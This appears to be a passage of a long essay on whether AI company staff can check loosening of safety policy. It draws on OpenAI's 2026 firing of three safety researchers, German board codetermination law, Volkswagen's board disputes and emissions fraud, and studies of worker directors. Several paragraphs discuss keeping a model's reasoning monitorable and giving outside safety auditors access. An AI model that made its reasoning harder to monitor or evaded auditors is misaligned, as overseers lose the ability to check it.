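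On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and a week later OpenAI fired them, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

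OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October without naming anyone. Its statement, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and they describe different circumstances:

- Korbak was part of the team working with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with an outsider through unsanctioned channels. He had exchanged messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had hired to help.
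- Balesni had shared his proposal with Greenblatt. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.
- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but he denies being the source. The company says it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also says Wang's access was not itself a problem.

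The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside it, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to allow open discussion with outside researchers. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

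OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what it was.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks most outside commentators believe the researchers, but accepts that OpenAI could have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. Both accounts may be partly true, since people who work closely with outside safety groups have more chances to break a rule about outside contacts. They also have more need to know exactly what the rule is, and the letter asked OpenAI to spell it out.

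OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Zvi points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is better evidence. In October OpenAI reported a pilot in which researchers from METR and Greenblatt's former employer, Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

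Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the news by saying he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Another OpenAI employee, David Robinson, resigned around the time of the dismissals, though not necessarily because of them, and criticised the company's attitude to risk, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

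The dismissals made it harder for staff to organise, whatever the reason for them. The three had been central to the July letter, the METR inquiry and the campaign to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

### The Preparedness Framework

None of these campaigns was about a change to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, moving the risk of AI persuasion to other company rules, and was rewriting it again in August 2026, this time with tougher safeguards.

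It is unclear whether employees influenced either revision. The 2025 change came before the campaigns described here. The 2026 rewrite followed the Hugging Face attack, which would have given executives a strong reason to tighten the rules even if no employee had complained. Many staff wanted more caution and may have argued for it internally. However, Curi credits researchers with influence over state bills but does not mention the framework. The rewrite was meant to make the rules stricter, so it is not evidence of whether staff could have stopped OpenAI from loosening them.

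Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026)). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. It also puts the people who check models under an executive who is responsible for research as well. During the METR inquiry, Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

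Written rules could matter a great deal in the dispute over readable reasoning. Pachocki acknowledged in September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI has now said it agrees with the fired researchers about preserving monitorability, but it could easily abandon that position quietly. If the framework set a minimum standard for monitorability, employees could point to any lowering of it as a loosening of the rules, and a staff-consent rule could cover the change.

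### Why a few researchers count for more

OpenAI's leaders have reason to listen to their researchers, who are very hard to replace. A Brookings article attributes the researchers' power to supply and demand. An ordinary technology company can draw on thousands of qualified people, but an AI laboratory could fail if it lost staff. Astral Codex Ten values a good AI researcher at tens of millions of dollars, and argues that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their company would negotiate whether or not the law required it.

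Being hard to replace protects employees more as a group than individually. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were respected specialists, but OpenAI still decided it could do without them. A company can cope with losing three researchers much more easily than with a walkout by dozens, so even employees with scarce skills need colleagues who will act with them.

"Staff power" is a misleading name for much of what happened at OpenAI in 2026. The most influential people were research scientists, some of them very highly paid, and the best-known signatories of the July letter were senior managers. Someone in sales, recruitment or customer support could sign the same letter, but executives would have much less to fear from their resignation. The researchers' success with Brockman does not show that the wider workforce could have stopped him, or that it wanted to.

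Their influence may also fade as AI automates research jobs, and the newsletter Obsolete argues that it is already near its peak. If employees had a legal vote, each vote would count equally, however easy the employee was to replace, so the researchers who now have the most influence would have to win over colleagues in sales and support.

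## How German law gives workers board seats and votes

German law already lets employees in larger companies elect up to half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. The chair usually comes from the shareholders' side and can break a tie, so even with half the seats, employees can normally stop a proposal only when the shareholders' representatives disagree among themselves.

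### Three sets of rules

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the company, and the supervisory board oversees the management board without taking over its work. Employees sit on the supervisory board, and their share of the seats depends mainly on the company's size and industry.

| Rules | Companies covered | Employee seats |
|---|---|---|
| One-Third Participation Act (2004) | More than 500 employees | One third |
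| Codetermination Act (1976) | More than 2,000 employees | Half |
| Coal and steel acts (1951 and 1956) | Coal, iron and steel companies | Equal to the shareholders' seats, with a neutral further member |

The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, 2004) gives employees three seats on a board of nine. If all nine members vote, the employee representatives need two shareholder representatives to join them to defeat a proposal.

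The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) gives shareholders and employees equal numbers of seats on a company's supervisory board. Each side has six seats in a company with up to 10,000 employees, eight in one with up to 20,000, and ten in a larger one.

The coal and steel rules are older and stronger. According to EBSCO, they grew out of the unions' push for a larger role in companies after the Second World War, which won employee representatives equal voting rights in 1951. The other board members nominate the additional member, so shareholders cannot outvote a united employee side without the support of someone they did not choose alone. These rules would cover an AI developer only if it also produced coal or steel.

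Both general acts exempt companies that directly and mainly pursue certain aims, including scientific, educational and charitable ones. A non-profit AI research institute might qualify. A company that sells access to its models would find it harder to qualify, even if most of its staff were scientists.

### Who can vote and stand

Under the 1976 act, employees aged 18 or over can vote. In companies with more than 8,000 employees, they normally elect delegates, who then choose the workers' board members. Smaller companies normally hold direct elections.

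On a board of 20, the ten employee seats go to seven people who work for the company and three trade union representatives. The seven must have worked there, or elsewhere in the group, for at least a year. One of the seven must come from the executive staff, senior employees who include managers with the power to hire and dismiss. The executive staff pick the candidates for that seat in their own secret ballot, and the delegates or the whole electorate then choose between them. Unions nominate the candidates for the three union seats, and these candidates need not work for the company.

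Ordinary employees of an AI company would therefore hold only six of the 20 seats. The senior manager might agree with the executives about a safety policy, and the union officials might care more about jobs and pay than about which models the company releases. If one of the ten worker representatives voted with all ten shareholder representatives, the shareholders would win 11–9 without a tie-breaking vote.

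### How the chair breaks a tie

Suppose a German AI company has a 20-member board, and its executives need the board's approval to loosen the safety policy. All ten shareholder representatives support the change and all ten employee representatives oppose it.

1. The first ballot ends 10–10. The proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, so it does not pass.
2. The board votes again on the same proposal, and the result is again 10–10.
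3. The chair now has a casting vote and uses it in favour. The proposal passes 11–10.

The outcome depends on who the chair is. The board first tries to elect a chair and a deputy by a two-thirds majority of all its seats, or 14 votes on a board of 20, so neither side can do it alone. If that fails, the shareholder representatives elect the chair and the employee representatives elect the deputy. Employee representatives who refuse to support the shareholders' candidate therefore lose their say over the chair. The deputy never has a casting vote, even when standing in for the chair. At Siemens Healthineers, for example, the deputy elected under the act was Dorothea Simon, who chaired the general works council.

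The employee representatives could not block the proposal by walking out either. Half the members are enough for a valid vote, so the ten shareholder representatives could pass it on their own. Wooldridge (2011), in *Employee participation under German company law*, calls the system "quasi-paritative", which is a fair description because the two sides have equal seats but unequal votes.

In May 2024 the board of the steel and engineering group thyssenkrupp approved selling 20% of the steel business to an energy company. thyssenkrupp (2024) announced that the chair's casting vote had decided the matter, with the employee representatives voting against. In 2025 the board's deputy chair, the union leader Jürgen Kerner, said he would vote against a new contract for the chief executive because of "fundamental distrust". The board extended the contract anyway, and Steitz and Käckenhoff reported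 that the company would not say whether the chair had needed the casting vote.

### When a shareholder representative breaks ranks

The chair gets a casting vote only after two ties. If one shareholder representative sides with the employees, the proposal to loosen the safety policy fails 11–9 on the first ballot. If that representative abstains instead, it still fails, 10–9, because only votes cast count.

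Something similar happened at Volkswagen on 12 September 2008, while Porsche was trying to take control of the company. Employee representatives wanted Porsche to get the supervisory board's approval before it cooperated with Volkswagen's Audi division. The board's chair, Ferdinand Piëch, belonged to one of the families behind Porsche but was feuding with his cousin, Porsche's chair, and he stayed away from the vote. Automotive News Europe's *Piech stymies Porsche over Audi* (2008) reported that ten labour representatives outvoted the nine remaining shareholder representatives. DW's *Family feud splits Volkswagen* describes the result as a tie, but the 10–9 count fits better with the motion having passed, because a tied motion would have failed without the chair's casting vote.

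The employees also applied informal pressure. About 40,000 workers had rallied at Volkswagen's headquarters that morning, according to DW's *Porsche Suffers Setback in Volkswagen Struggle* (2008).

Porsche SE's *The Porsche and Piech families have agreed* mentions that the board set up a committee on special business relationships at the same meeting. The board dissolved what appears to be the same committee in September 2012. Volkswagen's *Conflicts of interest*, part of the company's 2013 annual report, shows that another board committee was still approving individual deals with Porsche after that. The requirement that employees had been able to win because one man was absent therefore lasted for years.

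But employees cannot plan on a family feud. At an AI company, a more dependable source of dissent might be a director chosen by a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If such a director held one of the ten shareholder seats and valued the existing safety policy, the employees' ten votes would be enough to protect it. (Volkswagen's employees have a further protection, a two-thirds rule in a separate law that the 1976 act leaves in place.)

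### What the board decides

The supervisory board's main power is to appoint the executives, for up to five years at a time. Under the 1976 act, an appointment first needs two thirds of the members' votes. If no candidate gets that many, a four-member mediation committee has a month to propose one, and a simple majority of the members is then enough. If that vote also fails, the chair has a casting vote in the next round.

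Dismissing an executive follows the same steps and also requires a serious reason, such as gross neglect of duty. Employees can therefore delay the appointment of a chief executive they distrust, but they cannot prevent it if the shareholders' representatives all vote together. They also cannot dismiss a chief executive by themselves for loosening a safety policy.

Executives run the company, which would normally include writing its safety policy. However, section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the company's by-laws or the supervisory board to list "certain types of business transactions" (in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation) that executives may carry out only with the board's consent. The board cannot leave the decision about what goes on its list to a committee.

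The act neither mentions nor excludes safety policies, but its wording could cause two problems. A policy amendment is not obviously a business transaction, and because the supervisory board may not take over management, an item as broad as "all safety decisions" could be challenged. A company could reduce both problems by listing specific actions that a looser policy would allow, such as releasing a model above a stated risk level without the current policy's safeguards, or signing a contract for military use. The list would also have to define the risk level, so that executives could not change it. A carefully worded item would probably be valid, but the act does not settle the question.

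Even with the item on the list, employees would not have a veto, because a united shareholder side could approve the loosening with the chair's casting vote. If a board resolution put the item on the list, the same majority could remove it. Putting it in the by-laws would protect it better from the board, but shareholders could still change the by-laws.

If a shareholder representative sided with the employee representatives and the board refused consent, the executives could still take the question to the shareholders' meeting, where three quarters of the votes cast can override the refusal. A founder with more than a quarter of the votes could block the override, but employees can't vote at the meeting unless they own shares.

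Executives who ignored the list would breach their duties to the company. But a contract they signed without consent would generally remain valid, because the act does not let a company limit its management board's power to represent it to outsiders. A model release raises a similar practical problem, because a later finding that the executives needed consent would not undo the release.

The list would at least bring the proposal to a meeting where employee representatives could question it. Even without the list, the representatives have some rights to information. Executives must report on their intended business policy at least once a year. Any board member can demand an additional report to the whole board, and can also demand a meeting, which must take place within two weeks.

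### Works councils

Employees elect a works council at their workplace. It is separate from the supervisory board and has more power on some subjects. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act lists the subjects on which an employer needs the works council's agreement, including working hours, leave arrangements and technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, and its decision replaces their agreement. The works council can therefore delay new monitoring software until the committee rules, but the committee may allow it.

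Courts have interpreted the monitoring right broadly. *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung modernisieren* (2026), a statement by Südwesttextil, an employers' association that wants to narrow the right, explains that a device can be covered merely because it can monitor people. The association fears that this will extend the right to more and more of a company's software. In July 2026 Germany's governing parties announced that they wanted to make AI-related software and equipment quicker to introduce.

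The section 87 list does not include the release of a dangerous model. Its one safety item covers accidents at work and occupational diseases, not harm to customers or the public. The act's newer provisions on AI cover the employer's use of AI at work. For example, an employer must tell the works council about plans to use AI in working procedures, and the council can call in an expert to assess them. The act also bars the council from acting unilaterally to interfere in management.

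Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must set up a finance committee, which is more involved in product decisions. The employer informs the committee about production and investment programmes and discusses them with it. The committee cannot block these programmes, and the employer may withhold documents if sharing them would put trade secrets at risk.

An employer and a works council can also make voluntary agreements on other subjects. Even if one of these could cover model releases, the company could normally end it with three months' notice.

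The monitoring right could make a safety policy harder to tighten. If an AI company wanted to record every time a researcher opens a model's files, to prevent theft, the works council could delay the system because the records would also show how employees behave. The right covers the introduction and use of monitoring devices but does not mention their removal, so the company could probably drop the safeguard later without asking the council.

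Works councils may be more useful to employees who fear for their jobs after objecting to a loosening of safety policy. The employer must consult the council and give its reasons before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council usually cannot forbid a dismissal. But if it objects to an ordinary dismissal on one of the grounds in the act and the employee goes to court, the employee can generally stay in the job until the case ends. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had worked at a German office with a works council, the company would have had to give the council its reasons first.

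### What employee representatives owe the company

Employee representatives on the supervisory board have the same legal duties as the other members. They must act with proper care and can be personally liable for damage if they do not. They are not liable for a business decision if they could reasonably believe they had adequate information and were acting in the company's best interests.

A representative could easily defend a vote against loosening a safety policy by arguing that an accident might ruin the company, or that customers relied on the company's promises. Arguing only that colleagues disliked the change, or that it was good for the company but bad for the world, would be riskier.

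Members must also keep confidential reports and board discussions secret. A representative who learned at a board meeting that executives planned to drop a safeguard could not warn colleagues or call a journalist. The campaigns at Google and OpenAI depended on employees finding out what their leaders were doing and telling others. A board seat would give a few employees earlier and better information, but make it much harder for them to use informal leverage. Works council members may pass business secrets to the employee representatives on the board, but the board members' own secrecy rule has no matching exception for passing secrets back.

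The 1976 act forbids a company to obstruct employee representatives in their board work or harm their careers because of it. Shareholders cannot vote them out, and their own electorate can remove them only by a three-quarters majority. Representatives who hold their seats as employees lose those seats if they leave the company.

### American companies with small German offices

These laws apply only to specified German types of company, so they would not put employees on the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic or any other American AI company with a small German office. A German subsidiary could be covered, but it would normally need more than 500 employees before they could elect a third of its board.

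The one-third act counts employees elsewhere in a group only if a formal control agreement exists between the companies or one has been fully integrated into the other. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule in June 2026 to a group with about 290 employees at the parent company, 80 at one subsidiary and 400 at each of two others, according to DATEV's *Keine wechselseitige Zurechnung von Arbeitnehmern*. Works councils argued that all these employees should count because the companies ran a joint establishment. The court disagreed, as Mondaq's *Update On Employee Participation In Management* (2026) explains. Only the subsidiary with 80 employees had a control agreement with the parent, so the relevant total was about 370, and the parent's board had no employee representatives even though the group employed nearly 1,200 people.

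The 1976 act counts a group's employees more generously. If a foreign company heads the group, the act applies to the highest German company through which it controls the others. An American AI company that employed more than 2,000 people under a German holding company would therefore have employees on the holding company's board. That board would oversee the German executives, but the American parent would still decide what its safety policy allowed. A control agreement with the parent would weaken the German board further. Lexology's *Corporate Governance Germany* (2022) notes that a stock corporation's two boards act independently of its shareholders unless it has such an agreement.

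An AI company founded in Germany could also avoid these rules. The companies in the June 2026 case had become European Companies, a legal form under EU law. They had no employee seats before the change and made no agreement on them, so they still had none afterward. Göres (2026), in *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*, reports that many firms get around the 1976 act. The share of large companies without an exemption that had equal boards fell from more than 67% in 2019 to just under 57% in 2025, according to figures from the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation (FinanzNachrichten, *Bericht*, 2026). The foundation and IG Metall, Germany's metalworkers' union, warn that a proposed European legal form called "EU Inc." would make avoidance easier (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher*, 2026).

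Works councils have a much lower threshold, since five eligible employees are enough to elect one. A small German office of OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have a works council with a say over software that monitors its staff, but no vote on whether the parent company loosened its safety policy.

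## Volkswagen: a real worker veto and what it protected

Employees at Volkswagen can block some decisions that every shareholder representative on the supervisory board supports, which employees at most German companies cannot do. The Volkswagen Act, which applies only to this company, requires two thirds of the board to approve building or relocating a plant. Employees have used their strong position to protect jobs and factories. But they also held half the board seats from 2007 to 2015, while Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests.

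### The two-thirds rule

Volkswagen was state-owned until 1960, when the Volkswagen Act allowed the government to privatise it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016). The German state of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters, kept a large stake. The act's most important clause for employees, set out in the German article *Das Volkswagen-Gesetz und die Rechtsprechung am EuGH*, requires two thirds of the supervisory board's members to approve any decision to establish or relocate a production site.

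Two thirds of the board's 20 seats is a little over 13, so a proposal for a new factory needs 14 votes. Even if all ten shareholder representatives support it, they need at least four employee representatives to vote with them. Any seven members can therefore block the plan. The chair's casting vote would bring the shareholders' side only to 11.

The rule also lets employee representatives block a plan when some of them defect. On an ordinary vote, a single employee representative who sides with the shareholders gives them a majority. Under the two-thirds rule, seven of the ten can still block the plan if the other three defect.

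If the same rule covered changes to an AI company's safety policy, executives would need at least four votes from the employee side. They might get those votes without persuading any ordinary employee, because ordinary employees hold only six of the ten employee seats and a veto takes seven.

The rule requires the support of two thirds of all members, not two thirds of the votes cast, so an absence can only help defeat a proposal. This differs from a vote decided by a majority of the votes cast, such as the one in 2008, when Ferdinand Piëch's absence let the employees' motion on Porsche pass by 10 votes to 9.

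Parts of the act are no longer in force. The EU's Court of Justice objected to the act's combination of a 20% cap on any shareholder's votes and a requirement of more than 80% for some shareholder decisions. It also objected to the right of the federal government and Lower Saxony to appoint two directors each. The government's bill removed the cap and the appointment rights. In it, the government explained that rules the court had not considered, including the two-thirds rule, could stay.

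The clause covers building and relocating plants but does not mention closing them. It still gives employees some power over closures, since a company that wants to replace a German factory with a new one abroad needs their consent to build it. But executives can also stop assigning new models to a plant and let production run out, which involves neither building nor relocating. Executives at an AI company might find a similar way around a veto that covered only one kind of change. For example, if employees could block a higher risk threshold, the company might keep the threshold and use easier tests.

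### Lower Saxony's votes

On matters outside the two-thirds rule, Volkswagen's employees need allies, and they usually have one in Lower Saxony, which holds two of the shareholder side's ten seats. According to Reuters' *Explainer-Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?* (2026), labour and the state together hold 12 of the 20 seats, enough to reject any restructuring plan.

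The state's seats go to politicians, including the state premier, Olaf Lies, and the education minister, Julia Willie Hamburg. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *CDU fordert Rückzug der Kultusministerin* reports that the opposition Christian Democrats want Hamburg to give up her seat to someone with more expertise.

Lower Saxony has its own reasons to side with workers, since voters tend to reward governments when jobs are plentiful. But it may not support every plant equally. Emden and Hanover are in Lower Saxony, which holds elections in 2027, while Zwickau is in the eastern state of Saxony, outside what Euronext calls the company's traditional power base. On their own, employees can veto only the building or relocation of plants. To block any other plan, they need the support of Lower Saxony or another shareholder representative.

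### The 2024 agreement

In 2024, Volkswagen's management and unions fought over the future of the company's German plants. After months of talks and warning strikes, which are short stoppages during negotiations, they agreed in December to cut up to 35,000 jobs in Germany, according to a timeline from Euronext (2026). The planned cuts were among the largest in the company's history.

Volkswagen Group's *Future Plan* (2026), an interview with the chief executive, Oliver Blume, puts the job cuts at around 50,000 by 2030, including those at the Audi and Porsche brands and the software company Cariad. The cuts are voluntary and rely mainly on early retirement. By July 2026, 37,000 people had signed agreements to leave.

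So employees gave up a great many jobs but largely controlled how they were cut. Those who wanted to stay were protected by existing agreements, which rule out compulsory redundancies at Volkswagen until the end of 2030. The plants at Emden, Hanover and Zwickau were still building vehicles in 2026, though vehicle production at the smaller Osnabrück plant was due to end as early as 2027.

The board seats only partly explain this. Volkswagen's workers also have a strong union, IG Metall, and they went on strike. But the executives negotiating with them knew that labour and Lower Saxony could vote down a plan, which made a settlement more attractive than a fight.

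### The plan the board rejected

The 2024 agreement held off the next dispute for about 18 months. In June 2026, sources disclosed that management was preparing a restructuring that could double the planned job cuts, shut four German plants and move the passenger-car and components businesses into separate companies. On 9 July, Blume presented the supervisory board with the plan, a package of about 150 pages and 45 resolutions, and the board did not adopt it.

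The company has not published the vote. Blume had known the board would reject the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Volkswagen Fights Chinese Competition—and Its Own Board—in Battle to Survive*, and Lies was among those who voted against it.

The rejection stopped only part of the plan. Blume said most of it was the responsibility of the executives who run the group, its brands and its subsidiaries, and needed no further approval. Executives at an AI company could say the same about many of the decisions that determine safety in practice, such as how many people work on testing or how long a test lasts.

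Management also considered asking a shareholders' meeting to override the board's refusal, which requires three quarters of the votes cast. According to Reuters, Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes, the Porsche and Piëch families' holding company 53.3%, Qatar 17% and other shareholders 9.7%.

If every shareholder voted and only Lower Saxony objected, the plan would get exactly 80%. That would be enough under the general rule, but not under the Volkswagen Act, which typically requires more than 80% for major steps such as splitting off a business. People familiar with management's thinking told Reuters that management could argue the general rule takes priority. *Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that Lower Saxony's government warned the company against circumventing the act. A long court case might have followed.

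Both sides also campaigned in public. Blume defended the plan at a meeting of about 10,000 employees in Wolfsburg, some of whom booed him. Daniela Cavallo, who chairs the group works council, told the meeting that because of the company's history, "Volkswagen also belongs to us, the employees." She accepted that the company was in trouble but wanted a detailed strategy before anyone decided on job cuts.

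### The September compromise

On 3 September the board unanimously approved a revised plan. *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan* (Amann, Steitz and Dey) reports that the plan avoided a major clash with the unions by setting aside the idea of a shareholders' meeting. El Financiero's *¿Qué pasa con Volkswagen?* (2026) describes what each side obtained.

| Issue | What management had wanted | What the board agreed |
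|---|---|---|
| Jobs | About 50,000 further cuts worldwide | About 50,000, which the works council calls a planning assumption and not a fixed target |
| Four German plants | Possible closure | No closure for now, but no competitive production plan once current models end between 2031 and 2034 |
| Passenger-car and components businesses | Separate companies | No separation |

Employees won time for the four plants but no guarantee that they would survive. In its statement, Volkswagen Group asks management to develop a plan for its European factories by the end of June 2027 and to look for other uses for the four. If nobody finds one, employees will have only delayed the closures. The delay still helps a 58-year-old worker in Emden who can retire before production ends. A delay would help less in AI, because a dangerous model might still be dangerous if it were released a year late.

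The board also agreed to limit its approval rights to measures that matter for the whole group, as is common at large listed German companies. Labour had fiercely opposed attempts to weaken codetermination, yet its representatives voted for a package that leaves fewer decisions to the board, where they and Lower Saxony have a majority. The change should not affect the two-thirds rule, which is set by law and which the board cannot repeal.

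Volkswagen's employees traded their consent on one subject for promises on another, a kind of bargain that Tsebelis's theory does not consider. An AI company's staff could likewise approve a looser safety policy in return for job guarantees or more shares. A consent rule would not prevent that trade unless it kept votes on safety separate from negotiations over pay and jobs.

Volkswagen's shares rose 7.9% in Frankfurt that day, and Deutsche Bank analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that the decision removed doubts about whether the company could still make difficult decisions. Those doubts suggest that employees had real power, because investors would probably not have worried about a veto that executives could ignore.

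### The emissions fraud

Between 2007 and 2015 Volkswagen fitted at least eleven million vehicles with a "defeat device", which made them appear to meet emissions limits in official tests. On the road they produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs. American regulators exposed the fraud in September 2015.

Employee representatives held 10 of the 20 board seats throughout. In *The Bug At Volkswagen*, Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) argue that the board's composition, including codetermination, helps explain the company's culture of wrongdoing. They argue that the employee representatives' presence made the board less likely to find out about the device, though they do not accuse the representatives of knowing about it. They give several reasons in their summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog.

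One argument concerns the board's duty to supervise the company's employees. Employees who sit on the board are partly supervising themselves and may prefer weak controls. Elson and his colleagues accept that internal controls exist mainly to catch people who avoid work, but they expect them to uncover illegal acts too.

They also argue that shareholder representatives respond to codetermination by keeping work away from the full board. These directors may deal with management privately, hold fewer formal meetings or send out papers just before a meeting. The full board then knows too little to question anything. If this happens, adding employee directors weakens oversight even when the new directors are conscientious.

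The remaining part of the argument is that the controlling family, the workforce and the state of Lower Saxony all benefited from Volkswagen's growth, so nobody had much reason to ask how the company was achieving it. Piëch, Volkswagen's chief executive and later chair of its supervisory board, wanted to make it the world's largest carmaker. Employees and Lower Saxony also wanted growth because it created jobs.

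Elson and his colleagues cite a dispute early in 2015 as evidence of this alliance's strength. Piëch tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, because he was unhappy with the company's performance. Lower Saxony, the head of the works council and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche supported Winterkorn, and Piëch had to leave. The fraud became public a few months later. Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, Volkswagen's employee representatives had helped a chief executive survive an attempt by the chair or the board to dismiss him. Their support for Winterkorn does not show that they knew about the device, and Piëch had not accused him of cheating.

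### Was codetermination to blame?

The argument about shared goals is the most convincing of the three. The argument about self-supervision fits the facts less well, because the people who installed the device were helping Volkswagen sell cars, not avoiding work. A board looking for idle employees could easily have missed them. The claim about informal board work is plausible, but the authors' summary describes it as common at German companies and gives no example from the emissions case.

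Shareholder representatives failed as well. They also held ten seats, and the chair had the casting vote. The Porsche and Piëch families controlled 50.7% of the shareholder votes and five of the board seats, so they had the power to demand better controls and a great deal to lose. Elson and his colleagues call it a puzzle that such powerful owners let this happen. Employee representatives may have made the board less effective, but the shareholders could have asked about the diesel engines without their permission.

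Volkswagen's ownership also makes it a poor test of codetermination. Most German companies with worker directors do not have a family with majority control and a state government on the same board. The paper blames worker representation, family control and state ownership, and one company cannot show how much each contributed. A reply published by ECGI, a corporate governance research network, describes Volkswagen as a story of expansion at all costs, a hierarchical culture, and close-knit family and state ownership.

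Companies without worker directors also commit serious fraud. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had none. Determining whether worker directors make fraud more or less likely would require comparing many companies.

Still, the critics are right that employee leaders who help shape a company's strategy will find it harder to investigate how managers carry it out. openDemocracy notes that observers describe labour's role at Volkswagen as "co-management" because the unions there are so powerful. Staff representatives at an AI company could have the same difficulty if they had helped plan its next model.

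### Why the veto did not protect outsiders

The two-thirds rule covers plants and not engines, so even employee representatives who cared about air pollution could not have used it against the fraud. A wider majority on the board also offered little protection, because executives who are breaking the law do not bring their plans to the supervisory board for a vote.

A staff-consent rule at an AI company would have the same gap. It could stop executives from openly lowering a safety standard, but not from claiming to meet the standard while ignoring it. It could also make concealment more tempting, since executives who expected staff to refuse a change might secretly ignore the standard instead of asking. To catch violations like these, a company would need people with access to test results and the freedom to report what they found.

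Public officials on the board did not close the gap either, even though Lower Saxony's government answered to voters who breathed the exhaust as well as to those who built the cars. Elson and his colleagues found no evidence that politicians took part in the fraud, but argue that the state put jobs ahead of checking whether the company obeyed the law.

Employees also had some interest in honest emissions tests, because the scandal eventually cost Volkswagen a lot of money and put jobs at risk. But that risk was distant and hidden, while the jobs that came with growth were immediate. The veto gave employees a legal right to block certain decisions that threatened what they already cared about. Parliament had not designed it to protect other people from the company's products, and employees would have needed a different right and better information to use their board seats for that purpose.

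## What studies of worker directors have found

Volkswagen is too unusual to show what worker directors do elsewhere. Economists have studied thousands of companies in Germany, Finland, Norway and France, and the most careful studies find that worker directors have little effect on pay and do no clear harm to the business. But most of these directors were in a minority on their boards, which gave them much less power than a veto would. Economists have also studied the effects on workers and owners much more than the effects on the public.

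### A cutoff date in Germany

Simple comparisons of companies with and without worker directors are unreliable. The law usually ties worker board seats to company size, so companies with worker directors tend to be larger and may pay more for that reason alone. Assigning worker directors to companies at random would avoid this problem, and a German reform in 1994 came close to doing so.

Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers at least a third of the seats on the supervisory board, however few people they employed. The government wanted to abolish this rule for corporations with up to 500 employees, while the opposition wanted to keep it. Under a last-minute compromise, small corporations founded from 10 August 1994 onwards would have no worker directors, and older ones would have to keep theirs.

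Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. To check whether older companies simply differed from younger ones, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. They took wages from social security records and left out companies based in eastern Germany. The reform reduced workers' share of board seats. Among listed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the newer one.

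Pay hardly differed. Estimates of how much more the older corporations paid comparable workers ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the main comparison ruled out a difference of more than about 4%. Workers also did not receive a larger share of what their company produced.

Corporations with worker directors had more buildings, equipment, patents and other fixed assets per worker than those without. This contradicts a 1979 warning by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers with a say in running a company would start "eating it up", and that investors would then refuse to supply capital. The estimates imply 56% to 80% more fixed assets per worker, but they are too imprecise to be a reliable guide to the size of the gap.

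### Why companies with worker directors pay more

*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) used Norwegian records from 2004 to 2014 that covered about 1.6 million workers and 128,000 companies. Workers at companies with worker directors earned about 16% more per hour, but this simple comparison is misleading because some of the gap reflected differences between the workers. When people left a company without worker directors for one that had them, their pay still rose by about 4% compared with colleagues who moved to another company without them.

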